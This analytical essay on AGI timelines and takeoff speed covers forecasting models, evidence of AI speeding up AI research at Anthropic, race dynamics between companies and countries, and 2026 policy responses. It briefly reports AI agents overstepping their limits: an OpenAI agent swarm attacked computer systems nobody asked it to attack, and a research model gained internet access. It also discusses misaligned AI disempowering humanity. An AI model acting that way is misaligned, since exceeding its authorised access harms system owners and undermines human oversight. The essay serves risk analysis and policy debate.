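The software loop could also turn out to be weak. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips may spend most of their time waiting. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* discusses the economist Tom Cunningham's point that AI can do research on its own and still face diminishing returns. As long as people can do something useful that the AI can't, a company would make the easy improvements with AI and then need people for the rest. Many models of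 an intelligence explosion assume that AI does all of the work.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project built these forces into a simulation, which it published in December 2025. It has three stages.

The first stage ends with an "automated coder", AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. METR tracks the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The model extends the trend in task length to the point that the forecasters think would be enough for an automated coder. It then adjusts for slower growth in chips and staff, for the help AI gives to researchers, and for the possibility that the trend gets steeper.

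In the next stage, AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good directions and experiments and to learn from the results. Coding help speeds this up, though less if the company is short of chips for experiments. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all AI research without people.

From then on AI improves itself. The model's endpoint is superintelligence, which the project defines as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as far ahead of the best humans as they are ahead of the median professional. AGI in the strict sense arrives along the way, but the project calls its translation from research skill to general ability very rough.

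In some simulations this last stage takes months, while in others the acceleration stops until more chips arrive. In the fastest simulations, improvements in research taste are usually enough to make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last, even without more chips or better coding. Three numbers determine whether that happens: how much more the best researchers get from each experiment than the median researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

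With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43% chance of under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These take longer to get going than software research, but he thought a year might be enough for them to matter.

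### 17% and 35%

In the project's earlier forecast, made for *AI 2027*, each doubling of research speed took about 30% less time than the last, as in the top row of the table above. In the newer model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if taste is the only thing improving. With Lifland's settings, doubling times shrink at least as fast as in *AI 2027* in 17% of simulations.

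The project then looked only at simulations that produced a "superhuman coder" in 2027. This is a stronger milestone than the automated coder. It means AI that codes as productively as a company would if all its programmers were as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast, and had 30 copies each. Of the simulations that reached this milestone in 2027, 35% had such rapidly shrinking doublings.

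The link is moderate. The odds that a simulation has rapidly shrinking doublings rise from 17:83 overall to 35:65 among those that reach the milestone in 2027, so simulations with such doublings are about 2.6 times as likely as the others to reach it that year. Still, 65% of the early simulations don't have them.

This link comes from how the forecasters built the model, not from observation. Some of the model's settings make automation more powerful both before and after the superhuman coder, so a simulation that draws a high value for one of them gets an early date and shorter doublings. The forecasters also correlated how fast AI improves at coding with how fast it improves at taste. If they had left those two independent, the 35% figure would probably have been lower, though the shared settings might have kept it above 17%.

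The assumptions are reasonable. Someone who learns that AI became good at coding surprisingly fast should probably expect it to become good at choosing experiments fast too. But a reader who already believed this can't treat the 35% as further evidence for it.

Early arrival and a fast takeoff are also linked only through common causes. Each simulation first draws its settings, which determine whether taste alone will make the doublings shrink, and then produces an arrival date. Forcing the superhuman coder to arrive in 2027 in every simulation would return the share with rapidly shrinking doublings to 17%.

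In mid-2026 the project revised the model, which had overlooked that a better training method helps only after someone has trained a new AI system with it. The correction makes very fast takeoffs less likely, because the next generation of AI systems can't start work until its training ends, however quickly the current one has ideas. Lifland also raised his estimate of how fast research taste improves, based on new evidence, which makes them more likely. Together, the changes made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower, but the 17% and 35% figures predate them. In a quarter of his simulations, another of the project's forecasters now assumes that progress from an automated coder to AI that beats top experts takes at least six months, in case research has other steps that nobody can speed up.

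### How little AGI might need

Davidson's model produces a similar link from different assumptions. Its inputs include the effective compute needed for AGI and the smaller amount needed for AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess in 2023 was that AGI would need 10,000 times more. He measures takeoff as the time developers take to cross that gap.

If AGI needs little effective compute, the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI can't be large. If AGI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's systems, and AI can't yet do 20% of tasks, the gap is less than a factor of 1,000. If AGI needs a billion times as much, the gap could be anywhere from small to enormous. The 2023 post shows how Davidson's forecast changed with the compute AGI needs, measured with 2020 algorithms.

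| Length of takeoff | AGI needs about 10³⁶ operations | AGI needs about 10³¹ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% |

Cutting the compute needed to train AGI by a factor of 100,000 therefore raised the chance of a takeoff of under a year by 15 percentage points. Davidson warned that further arguments could easily change these figures. But like the AI Futures simulations, they suggest that early arrival makes a fast takeoff more likely, though not certain.

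Faster growth in effective compute is another common cause, because it both brings forward the AGI date in Davidson's model and shortens takeoff. Davidson's original settings had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI later measured about 12-fold. Without help from AI, developers would need about ten years to cross a 10,000-fold gap at the lower rate and less than four at the higher one. In the model, help from AI shortens the crossing by a further factor of about 2.5.

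A more speculative update lowers the compute requirement for AGI. If AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, the model implies that AGI needs about 2 × 10³² operations. With both changes, the time from AI that can do a small but significant part of the economy's work to AI that can do all of it falls from four years to two or three. The lower requirement depends on the 2.5% figure, however, which is a guess.

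The date AGI arrives seems to matter less for the speed of progress after AGI than before it. Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow AGI in under a year unless people chose to go slower, because so much AI labour would suddenly be available for research. He made that guess when his model put AGI in 2040. If he is right, early arrival mostly shortens the period before AGI, when people could practise on useful but less dangerous systems.

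### Gradual progress can bring AGI sooner

The same model also contains an opposite effect, in which a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner. For a given difficulty of building AGI, a wider gap between useful AI and AGI means that useful AI arrives earlier. It then speeds up the remaining research, so AGI comes sooner than if AI had become useful only just before it. When Davidson made takeoff two years shorter without changing the difficulty of AGI, AGI arrived three years later.

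Christiano had made a related argument in his 2018 post *Takeoff speeds*. He expected a slow takeoff, and pointed out that this means AI has large effects on the world sooner, since people use weaker systems widely before anyone has a very powerful one. "Slow" refers to how steeply progress rises at the end, not to a long period in which little happens.

So two things influence when AGI arrives, and they shift the takeoff forecast in opposite directions. The table gives an invented example that uses Davidson's trade-off and, like him, treats takeoff as ending when AGI arrives.

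| | Useful AI comes well before AGI | Useful AI comes just before AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is easy to build | AGI in 2030 after a 3-year takeoff | AGI in 2033 after a 1-year takeoff |
| AGI is hard to build | AGI in 2042 after a 5-year takeoff | AGI in 2045 after a 3-year takeoff |

If all four worlds are equally likely, the average takeoff is three years. Learning that AGI arrived by 2035 rules out all but the two easy worlds and lowers the average to two years. But learning that it arrived by 2030 leaves only one world, with a three-year takeoff, so the forecast returns to three years. A very early date may mean not only that AGI was easy to build but also that AI had been helping with research for some time.

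Forecasters disagree far more about how hard AGI is than about anything else in such a model, so difficulty should usually outweigh the other factors, and early arrival should be evidence of a faster takeoff. But the link could weaken or vanish at the earliest dates.

### Chips that pile up

When Kokotajlo explained his forecast in December 2025, he said he wasn't sure the AI Futures Model had the direction of the link right. Part of him thought takeoff should be extremely fast if AGI came late, because vast amounts of computing power would have accumulated by then and the first methods to reach AGI would probably use it inefficiently.

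Wasted computation adds to the compute overhang because it leaves room for quick savings. If the first AGI uses a hundred times as much computation as necessary, and AI researchers soon discover how to avoid this, the developer can run a hundred times as many copies on the same chips.

The size of the overhang depends on why AGI was late. Suppose the world has 100 times as many AI chips in 2045 as in 2030. If developers were missing only an idea, and an AGI built in 2045 is no larger than one built in 2030 would have been, they can run 100 times as many copies as they could have in 2030. If AGI was instead late because it needed 100 times as much training computation, they can run only 10 times as many, because under the scaling rule Davidson uses, a model that needs 100 times the training is about 10 times as large and so takes about 10 times as much computation to run. A ban on training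 runs has the same effect as a missing idea if factories keep making chips, which is why Kokotajlo worried about North Korea in his 2022 example.

Developers might also use some of the overhang before AGI, which would make its arrival earlier and more gradual. Davidson expected that if nobody could train AGI by about 2035, there would be enough computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best existing systems. Developers could have these systems reason for longer, or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. He thought this could bring AGI forward by about five years if AGI needed as much computation as he guessed.

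In February 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the overhang to argue for moving quickly. He wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that short timelines with a slow takeoff would be the safest combination, and that short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely because there will be less spare computing power.

One objection is that a company which brings AGI forward by buying more chips also encourages chipmakers to produce more. A year after Altman's essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production. If the push for early AGI expands production enough, the world could have at least as many chips when AGI arrives in 2029 as it would have had if AGI had arrived in 2040.

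Altman and the AI Futures Project don't contradict each other, because they are answering different questions. Altman was recommending early AGI, so he needed to know what effect bringing it forward would have. The 35% is about what to expect on learning that AGI has arrived early. Early arrival can be a sign of fast takeoff even if bringing AGI forward would slow takeoff down.

### Early AGI in a slow economy

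Some people expect AI to take over much of AI research soon but don't expect an intelligence explosion. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports on a workshop about automated AI research held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. Some observers see AI's growing part in research as a sign that full automation is coming and could bring rapid acceleration. Others see it as an ordinary extension of the software tools researchers have always used.

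Fast progress in AI could also come with slow change everywhere else. Davidson thought AI might go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years. But if AI did what people wanted, he expected its actual use to take around ten years to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. Businesses take time to reorganise, workers resist, and people would hesitate to hand over important decisions.

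This kind of slowness offers limited protection against catastrophe. An AI system can become dangerous inside the company that built it while most businesses are still deciding whether to buy it. Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it added even three trillion dollars a year to the world economy. He also pointed out that misaligned AI would act without permission, so its effects could grow much more suddenly than its abilities.

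### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Until recently, arguments about the software loop were based on very little data. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

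METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

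Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) He thinks the unreleased models, which METR also counted, rule out that pattern. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

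METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. But training isn't the only use of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done will also buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's, in which

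software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Progress doubles if labour and computing power both double, but rises by 46% if only labour doubles. After accounting for the extra computing power, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

The distinction matters for takeoff because a company with AGI could multiply its research labour much faster than its chips. In Tadepalli's formula, a hundred times more labour with the same chips would make software progress about 13 times as fast, which is a huge speedup but far less than a hundredfold. The formula puts no upper limit on the speedup from adding labour alone, so a real shortage of chips could hold progress back more than the formula implies.

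Davidson made a "strong" update towards early AGI after reading METR's assessment but only a "moderate" one towards an intelligence explosion. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI does more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, but he learned less about whether labour alone can drive research. A doubling of speed without a shortage of chips refutes the most extreme claims about such shortages, but shortages could still appear later.

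His two updates differ in size because the evidence bears more on when AGI arrives than on whether takeoff is fast. A developer that is moving faster and has less work left will probably arrive sooner, but that doesn't settle whether the acceleration will reinforce itself after AI has taken over the research. METR's estimate amounts to about one doubling in speed, and nobody can tell from one doubling whether the next will take more or less time.

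In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, also thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration." That threshold is roughly a doubling of the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

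By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, though it said AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. But in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

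These statements may be compatible. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a growing share of the research and only keeping progress from slowing. Google may also be some months behind Anthropic in using AI this way, or the two companies may be measuring different things. The evidence on Anthropic comes from an outside group, METR, which makes it more credible than a company's account of itself. But Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of the evidence METR could publish concerns tasks with clear answers.

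AI is probably making research at Anthropic noticeably faster, though perhaps by less than METR's central estimate. That makes early AGI more likely. It supports a fast takeoff less clearly, because people who expected gradual progress also predicted that AI would double the speed of research well before AGI. The next few doublings will be more informative, especially if a company achieves them without a matching increase in chips.

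### What making AGI come early would do

Early arrival may be linked to takeoff speed because of the kind of world in which it happens or because of the date itself. A forecaster who wants to know how a delay would affect takeoff has to separate these two reasons.

| If AGI comes early | Effect on takeoff when we learn the date | Effect on takeoff when someone changes the date |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements were probably cheap | Faster | None |
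| AI may have helped with research for longer | Slower | None |
| Fewer chips have piled up | Slower | Slower, unless buying chips is what brought AGI forward |
| Chip factories and other industries are less automated | Slower | Slower |
| Developers can still increase spending quickly | Faster | Faster |

The last row comes from Davidson's point that a takeoff of under a year would rely heavily on giving AI training a larger share of the world's chips. A late AGI might arrive when developers already use most of them and when chips have become harder to improve. So even the effects of the calendar don't all change takeoff speed in the same direction, and no one has measured any of them. The first row has the best support because two models built on different assumptions both produce it, but this is agreement between forecasters, not data.

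The total effect can have opposite signs in the two columns. In the earlier example, scaling is equally likely to be easy or hard, and AGI comes early in 80% of easy worlds and 20% of hard ones. Suppose fast takeoff is much more likely in easy worlds, and late arrival adds 10 percentage points to its probability in both kinds of world because more chips have accumulated.

| Chance of a fast takeoff | AGI comes early | AGI comes late |
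|---|---|---|
| Scaling is easy | 60% | 70% |
| Scaling is hard | 20% | 30% |

Someone who learns that AGI came early should put the chance of a fast takeoff at 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%, or 52%, and someone who learns that it came late should put it at 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30%, or 38%. But forcing AGI to come early in every world gives 40%, and forcing it to come late gives 50%. So in this example, early arrival is evidence of a fast takeoff, even though delaying AGI makes a fast takeoff more likely.

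The delay does harm only because the stock of chips grows in the meantime. If a treaty delayed AGI and also held that stock at its early level, the chance of a fast takeoff would stay at 40%, and the extra years could go to safety work.

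## Races, leading countries and government readiness

A treaty to delay AGI and limit the stock of chips would need the consent of the countries and companies competing to build AGI. Their race can make AGI arrive sooner, which leaves them less time to negotiate and so can prolong the race.

### How much a race brings AGI forward

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the speed of competing AI companies with the speed they would choose under a common rule. Its model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field, which is roughly AGI. In the model, three racing companies each put half of their computing power into building stronger AI and complete this period in 18 months. A rule that served their joint interest would cut that share to 0.06% and lengthen the period to 69 months.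 The chance of catastrophe during it would fall from 75% to 6%.

The two speeds differ because a racing company needs a much larger reduction in danger before it will accept a month of delay. Acting together, the companies would accept another month if it lowered the danger by 0.25 points of cumulative hazard (close to percentage points of risk when the risk is small), which is enough to make up for earning their money a month later. A racing company bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so it would need three times that reduction, or 0.75 points. Waiting also hurts its chance of winning the market, which raises the reduction it requires by another 7.5 points, to about 8.3.

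| Case in the model | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing companies | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, with speed half as important for winning | 29 months | 49% |
| Three companies, with speed twice as important for winning | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

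These figures describe a scenario and aren't estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the competition so that three companies would choose to go that fast. The model therefore can't show that real companies race this hard. It does show that if they do, impatience for profits is too weak to explain their speed, and the advantage of finishing first must account for most of the rest. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra months, even a common rule wouldn't slow the companies.

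### Speed and carelessness

Every company in Gan's main results spends 5% of its computing power on safety, however fierce the competition, so a race is dangerous in those results only because it is fast. If someone made the three companies take 69 months, the risk would fall to 6%, even if they were just as eager to beat each other.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that a race leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability, and that competition makes developers less willing to hold back a system that may not be safe. The second harm doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, because a company may ignore a bad test result to stay ahead as easily in 2045 as in 2029.

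*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that covers only carelessness about safety. Each firm has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability plus the safety it skips, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that no disaster follows. A firm values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, so e measures how much it minds losing.

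The leader can afford to be careful only up to a point. If it is any more careful, the second firm would rather cut its own safety and win than let the leader win safely. When the leader is ahead by Δ, this works out as

safety of the winner = Δ / e

or full safety if the lead is at least as large as e. Suppose firms think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, so e is 1. A leader with a lead of 0.3 can then afford a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If firms mind losing half as much, the same lead brings the risk down to 40%.

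This model doesn't include the date AGI arrives, so a delay helps only if it changes the lead or makes firms care less about losing. Skipping precautions also makes AGI arrive sooner. Rivalry of this kind therefore causes both the danger and the early arrival, which makes early arrival a sign of danger even though it doesn't cause it.

*To regulate or not* (2019) likewise assumes that careless participants move faster and save the cost of precautions, but it assumes that a disaster harms only the careless participant. An AGI catastrophe would harm everyone, which makes caution less rewarding because a careful company could still lose everything to a careless rival's mistake.

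In the Armstrong model, the range of firms' capabilities is narrow when AGI is easy to develop compared with making it safe. With two firms, e at 1 and capabilities spread evenly over a range 0.9 wide, the average lead is 0.3 and the average risk is 70%. If the range is 0.3 wide, the average lead is 0.1 and the average risk is 90%. Early arrival is evidence that AGI is easy to build, and so a reason to expect close rivals and careless development.

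### One country far ahead

Early AGI might instead arrive while one country has a long lead. American companies are ahead now, and the United States has great influence over the supply of advanced chips. China would have less time to catch up if AGI arrived in 2027 than if it arrived in 2045. In the appendix to their Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor each guessed how this would change the outcome. A country has a "decisive strategic advantage" when it is so far ahead that no other could stop it from getting its way.

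| The authors' guesses | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill: the United States, not China, wins the race to AGI | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| MacAskill: some country gains a decisive advantage | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| Taylor: the United States gains a decisive advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Taylor: China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Taylor: a coup in the United States, if it is dominant | 22% | 10% | 7% |

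The years mark when AI research becomes fully automated, and the figures come from an exercise that assumes AI itself doesn't take over. MacAskill and Taylor put little weight on these figures, writing that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have changed which of the three dates led to the best future.

Taylor expects more coups in worlds where AGI arrives early, because takeoff is faster and people are less prepared. She and MacAskill put the chance of extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources, at about 50% if China gains a decisive advantage. Multiplying Taylor's guesses together gives about 19 percentage points for the American route to that outcome if AGI arrives in 2027, 5.5 in 2035 and 2.5 in 2045, and 5, 15 and 25 for the Chinese route. Her overall figures of 24%, 20% and 25% change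 little with the date, but the more likely route shifts from American to Chinese. Forecasters who agree on all of this could still give different answers about early AGI, because only some would count a permanent AI-backed dictatorship as an existential catastrophe.

A long American lead should reduce the pressure to cut corners against China. In the Armstrong model, a big enough lead removes it. But a leading American company's closest competitor is usually another American company, and a national lead doesn't slow that competitor down. The lead is more useful to the US government, which could slow all its companies together without immediately falling behind China.

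Coming first may also matter more if AGI arrives early. MacAskill thinks a country is more likely to gain a decisive advantage if AGI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2045, so governments would have more to gain from winning the race and more to fear from losing it. In Gan's model, doubling the importance of speed raised the companies' research share from 50% to the 95% maximum. The model covers companies rather than governments, but governments would also find a rival's victory harder to tolerate if it were permanent.

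Officials also act on the lead they think they have, so the United States could be two years ahead and still behave as though it were two months ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors.

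Even a leader that knows it is ahead may not slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the best AI is more advanced than safety research can handle. If safety research is only slightly behind, the leader may pause, let its rival catch up, and then advance with it at a safe pace. If safety research is far behind, the leader keeps racing because pausing would take too long and give up too much. A leader is therefore least likely to slow down when safety research is furthest behind, as it may be if AGI comes early.

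The same model gives one reason for optimism about a race. In one example, a firm's progress raises its own profits twice as fast as it lowers its rival's, and safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development. Firms then can't sustain restraint if the hazard of racing is below 0.5 per unit of time. Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or hold back. Above 1, racing endlessly is no longer in their interest. A race all the way to AGI could therefore mean that developers knew the danger was low. But firms in the model know the hazard, while real developers have to guess it, so a race could just as well mean that they guessed too low.

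The risk of war doesn't rise or fall steadily with AGI's arrival date either. Taylor suggests that a very sudden takeoff might give one side a decisive advantage before the other considered fighting, while a very slow one would leave time for treaties. War might be most likely between these extremes. A later arrival also leaves more years for a war to start before AGI.

Early arrival probably means less competition between countries and more between American companies. The weaker international competition would not necessarily offset the stronger domestic competition, because only a government that was ready to act could turn a national lead into extra time for safety.

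### Toby Ord's 2028 and 2035

Ord's March 2026 essay for Forethought compares two possible arrival dates for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned. If such AI arrived in 2028, he expected the American president, leading companies and main technologies to be the same as when he wrote. He would bet that it arrived roughly as in *AI 2027*, with a laboratory recklessly starting a process in which AI improves itself.

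His bet rests on an inference from the arrival date. Ordinary progress would probably take longer than two years, so something must have sped it up, and self-improving AI is the obvious candidate. He also infers recklessness from the date, but a careful government project could somehow have finished by 2028 too.

By 2035 there will have been two more U.S. presidential elections. Ord thinks an investment bubble could have burst by then, ruining today's overextended leading companies and putting others in front. China might have invaded Taiwan or built a strong chip industry of its own. Increasingly capable AI might have pushed unemployment above 10%, making the public angry enough to support regulation that seems impossible today. He also points out how much changed in the nine years before he wrote, with a pandemic, the invasion of Ukraine and the growing isolation of the United States.

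Some of these changes would make governments readier and others would make agreement harder. Ord argues that 2035 would be less like the present, partly in predictable ways and partly by chance, but he doesn't claim that it would be safer. A forecaster can describe the politics of 2028 fairly well, but for 2035 she has to average over very different possible worlds.

The period before 2030 spans two US presidential terms, since the current one ends in January 2029. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28% chance of AGI arriving in this term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. Much of any forecast about government readiness by 2030 therefore depends on the outcome of the 2028 election.

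### Why AGI might be late

AGI could arrive late for different reasons, and those reasons have very different implications, so the later date in a forecast is not a neutral baseline in which everyone simply had more time.

| Why AGI was late | What this reveals about governments | The race when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Governments slowed it down | They could recognise a danger and act on it | Probably calmer, unless secret projects continued |
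| Investment collapsed | Very little | Weaker for a time, perhaps with new leaders |
| A war disrupted research or chip supplies | They failed to keep the peace | Probably fiercer and more military |
| AGI was hard to build | Very little | Could be anything |

Only the first reason is encouraging evidence about political capacity. Even then, a government might have acted only after a terrible accident, or slowed its own companies while a rival continued.

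Late arrival of AGI may be only weak evidence about whether governments can stop it. Suppose there are 200 equally likely futures, and AGI is technically possible by 2030 in 100 of them. Governments are capable of stopping it in 30 of those futures and in 30 of the other 100. In the 30 futures where AGI is possible by 2030 and governments can stop it, they act in time in 15.

AGI then arrives by 2030 in 85 futures and later in 115. Governments are capable in 15 of the 85 early futures (18%) and in 45 of the 115 late ones (39%), compared with 30% overall. The arrival date is therefore evidence of how capable governments are, even though they caused the delay in only 15 of the 115 late futures. In the other 100, AGI would have been late whatever governments did.

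If AGI arrives in 2029, then it is also true that no earlier war or financial crash was severe enough to delay it past 2030. A forecaster who compares early AGI with late AGI is therefore partly comparing a world that avoided such disasters with a group that includes some worlds where they happened. This makes late arrival look worse than a peaceful, deliberate delay would be. It may also make a government look foolish for wanting a delay, when the danger in the forecaster's late worlds came from a war.

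### What forecasters already know

In 2022, someone who assumed AGI would arrive by 2030 had to infer that companies would soon be racing and that governments would let them. By December 2026 she can see much of this, so she no longer has to infer that part from the assumption, just as she no longer has to infer that scaling would keep working. These facts still affect her estimate of the risk, but they affect it in the same way whether AGI comes early or late, unless their consequences change over time.

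The companies have openly discussed slowing down. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, then common limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). But *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) says that other forces were still pushing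 for acceleration.

The companies' own restraint has been brief or conditional. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI had also announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning in August. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. This finding supports a common rule, though a company that simply didn't want to slow down could make the same argument.

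American competition law may get in the way of such a rule. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). It is unclear how long the legal uncertainty will last. If AGI comes in 2028, it may arrive before the companies have a clear answer about what they are allowed to agree on.

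Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint is also harder to sustain when companies develop AI privately long before releasing it, because a company can build a larger lead before its rivals notice. Outside evaluators could help by checking what companies do before release. Gan considers the extreme case in which every company publishes its findings immediately, so that none can get ahead and all slow to the pace of the common rule. The model doesn't account for foreign competitors, who could read the findings too.

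The federal government has mostly chosen voluntary measures. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed President Trump's June order on reviewing frontier models. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's preferred term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Gan points out that it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In his model, requiring every company to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk from 75% to 54%, but the companies undo part of the benefit by racing faster.

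State laws go further in some respects. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York and Illinois laws with similar aims take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. These laws have already passed, so both early and late futures include them, but how much they help may still depend on when AGI arrives. AGI in 2027 would arrive before the first compulsory audit, while AGI in 2035 would arrive after several.

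The United States and China have also started to talk. In September they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments promise to "exchange views" but don't mention limits on development. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

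That same week, on 19 November, a US rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule could extend the American lead if AGI comes soon. But by 2035 it might have reduced that lead, if Ord is right that restrictions encourage China to build its own industry.

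We already know that companies are racing, that Washington prefers voluntary agreements, and that the two governments are talking, so assuming early AGI adds no evidence on those points. But if AGI arrives by 2030, probably no company or government will have imposed a lasting and effective limit on the speed of AI development before then. This barely changes the forecast of someone who gave such a limit a 5% chance, while someone who expected the September proposals to succeed would have to become much less confident in them.

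The proposals also show that an approaching date can make people more willing to cooperate. Amodei says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He changed his mind as AI began to speed up its own development and after a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. If fear of imminent AGI is what makes rivals negotiate, they may never use ten quiet years to do so. An early date could motivate them to negotiate but leave too little time to turn a promise into limits that each side can check.

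## Dividing the risk gap between preparation time and correlated facts

When a forecaster gives a higher risk for early AGI than for late AGI, the two numbers don't show how much of the gap comes from lost preparation time and how much from correlated facts, the other features of the world that an early date makes more likely. Demographers and economists often divide up differences between two groups, and their method also works for AGI if the forecaster supplies a few more numbers.

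### Kitagawa's method

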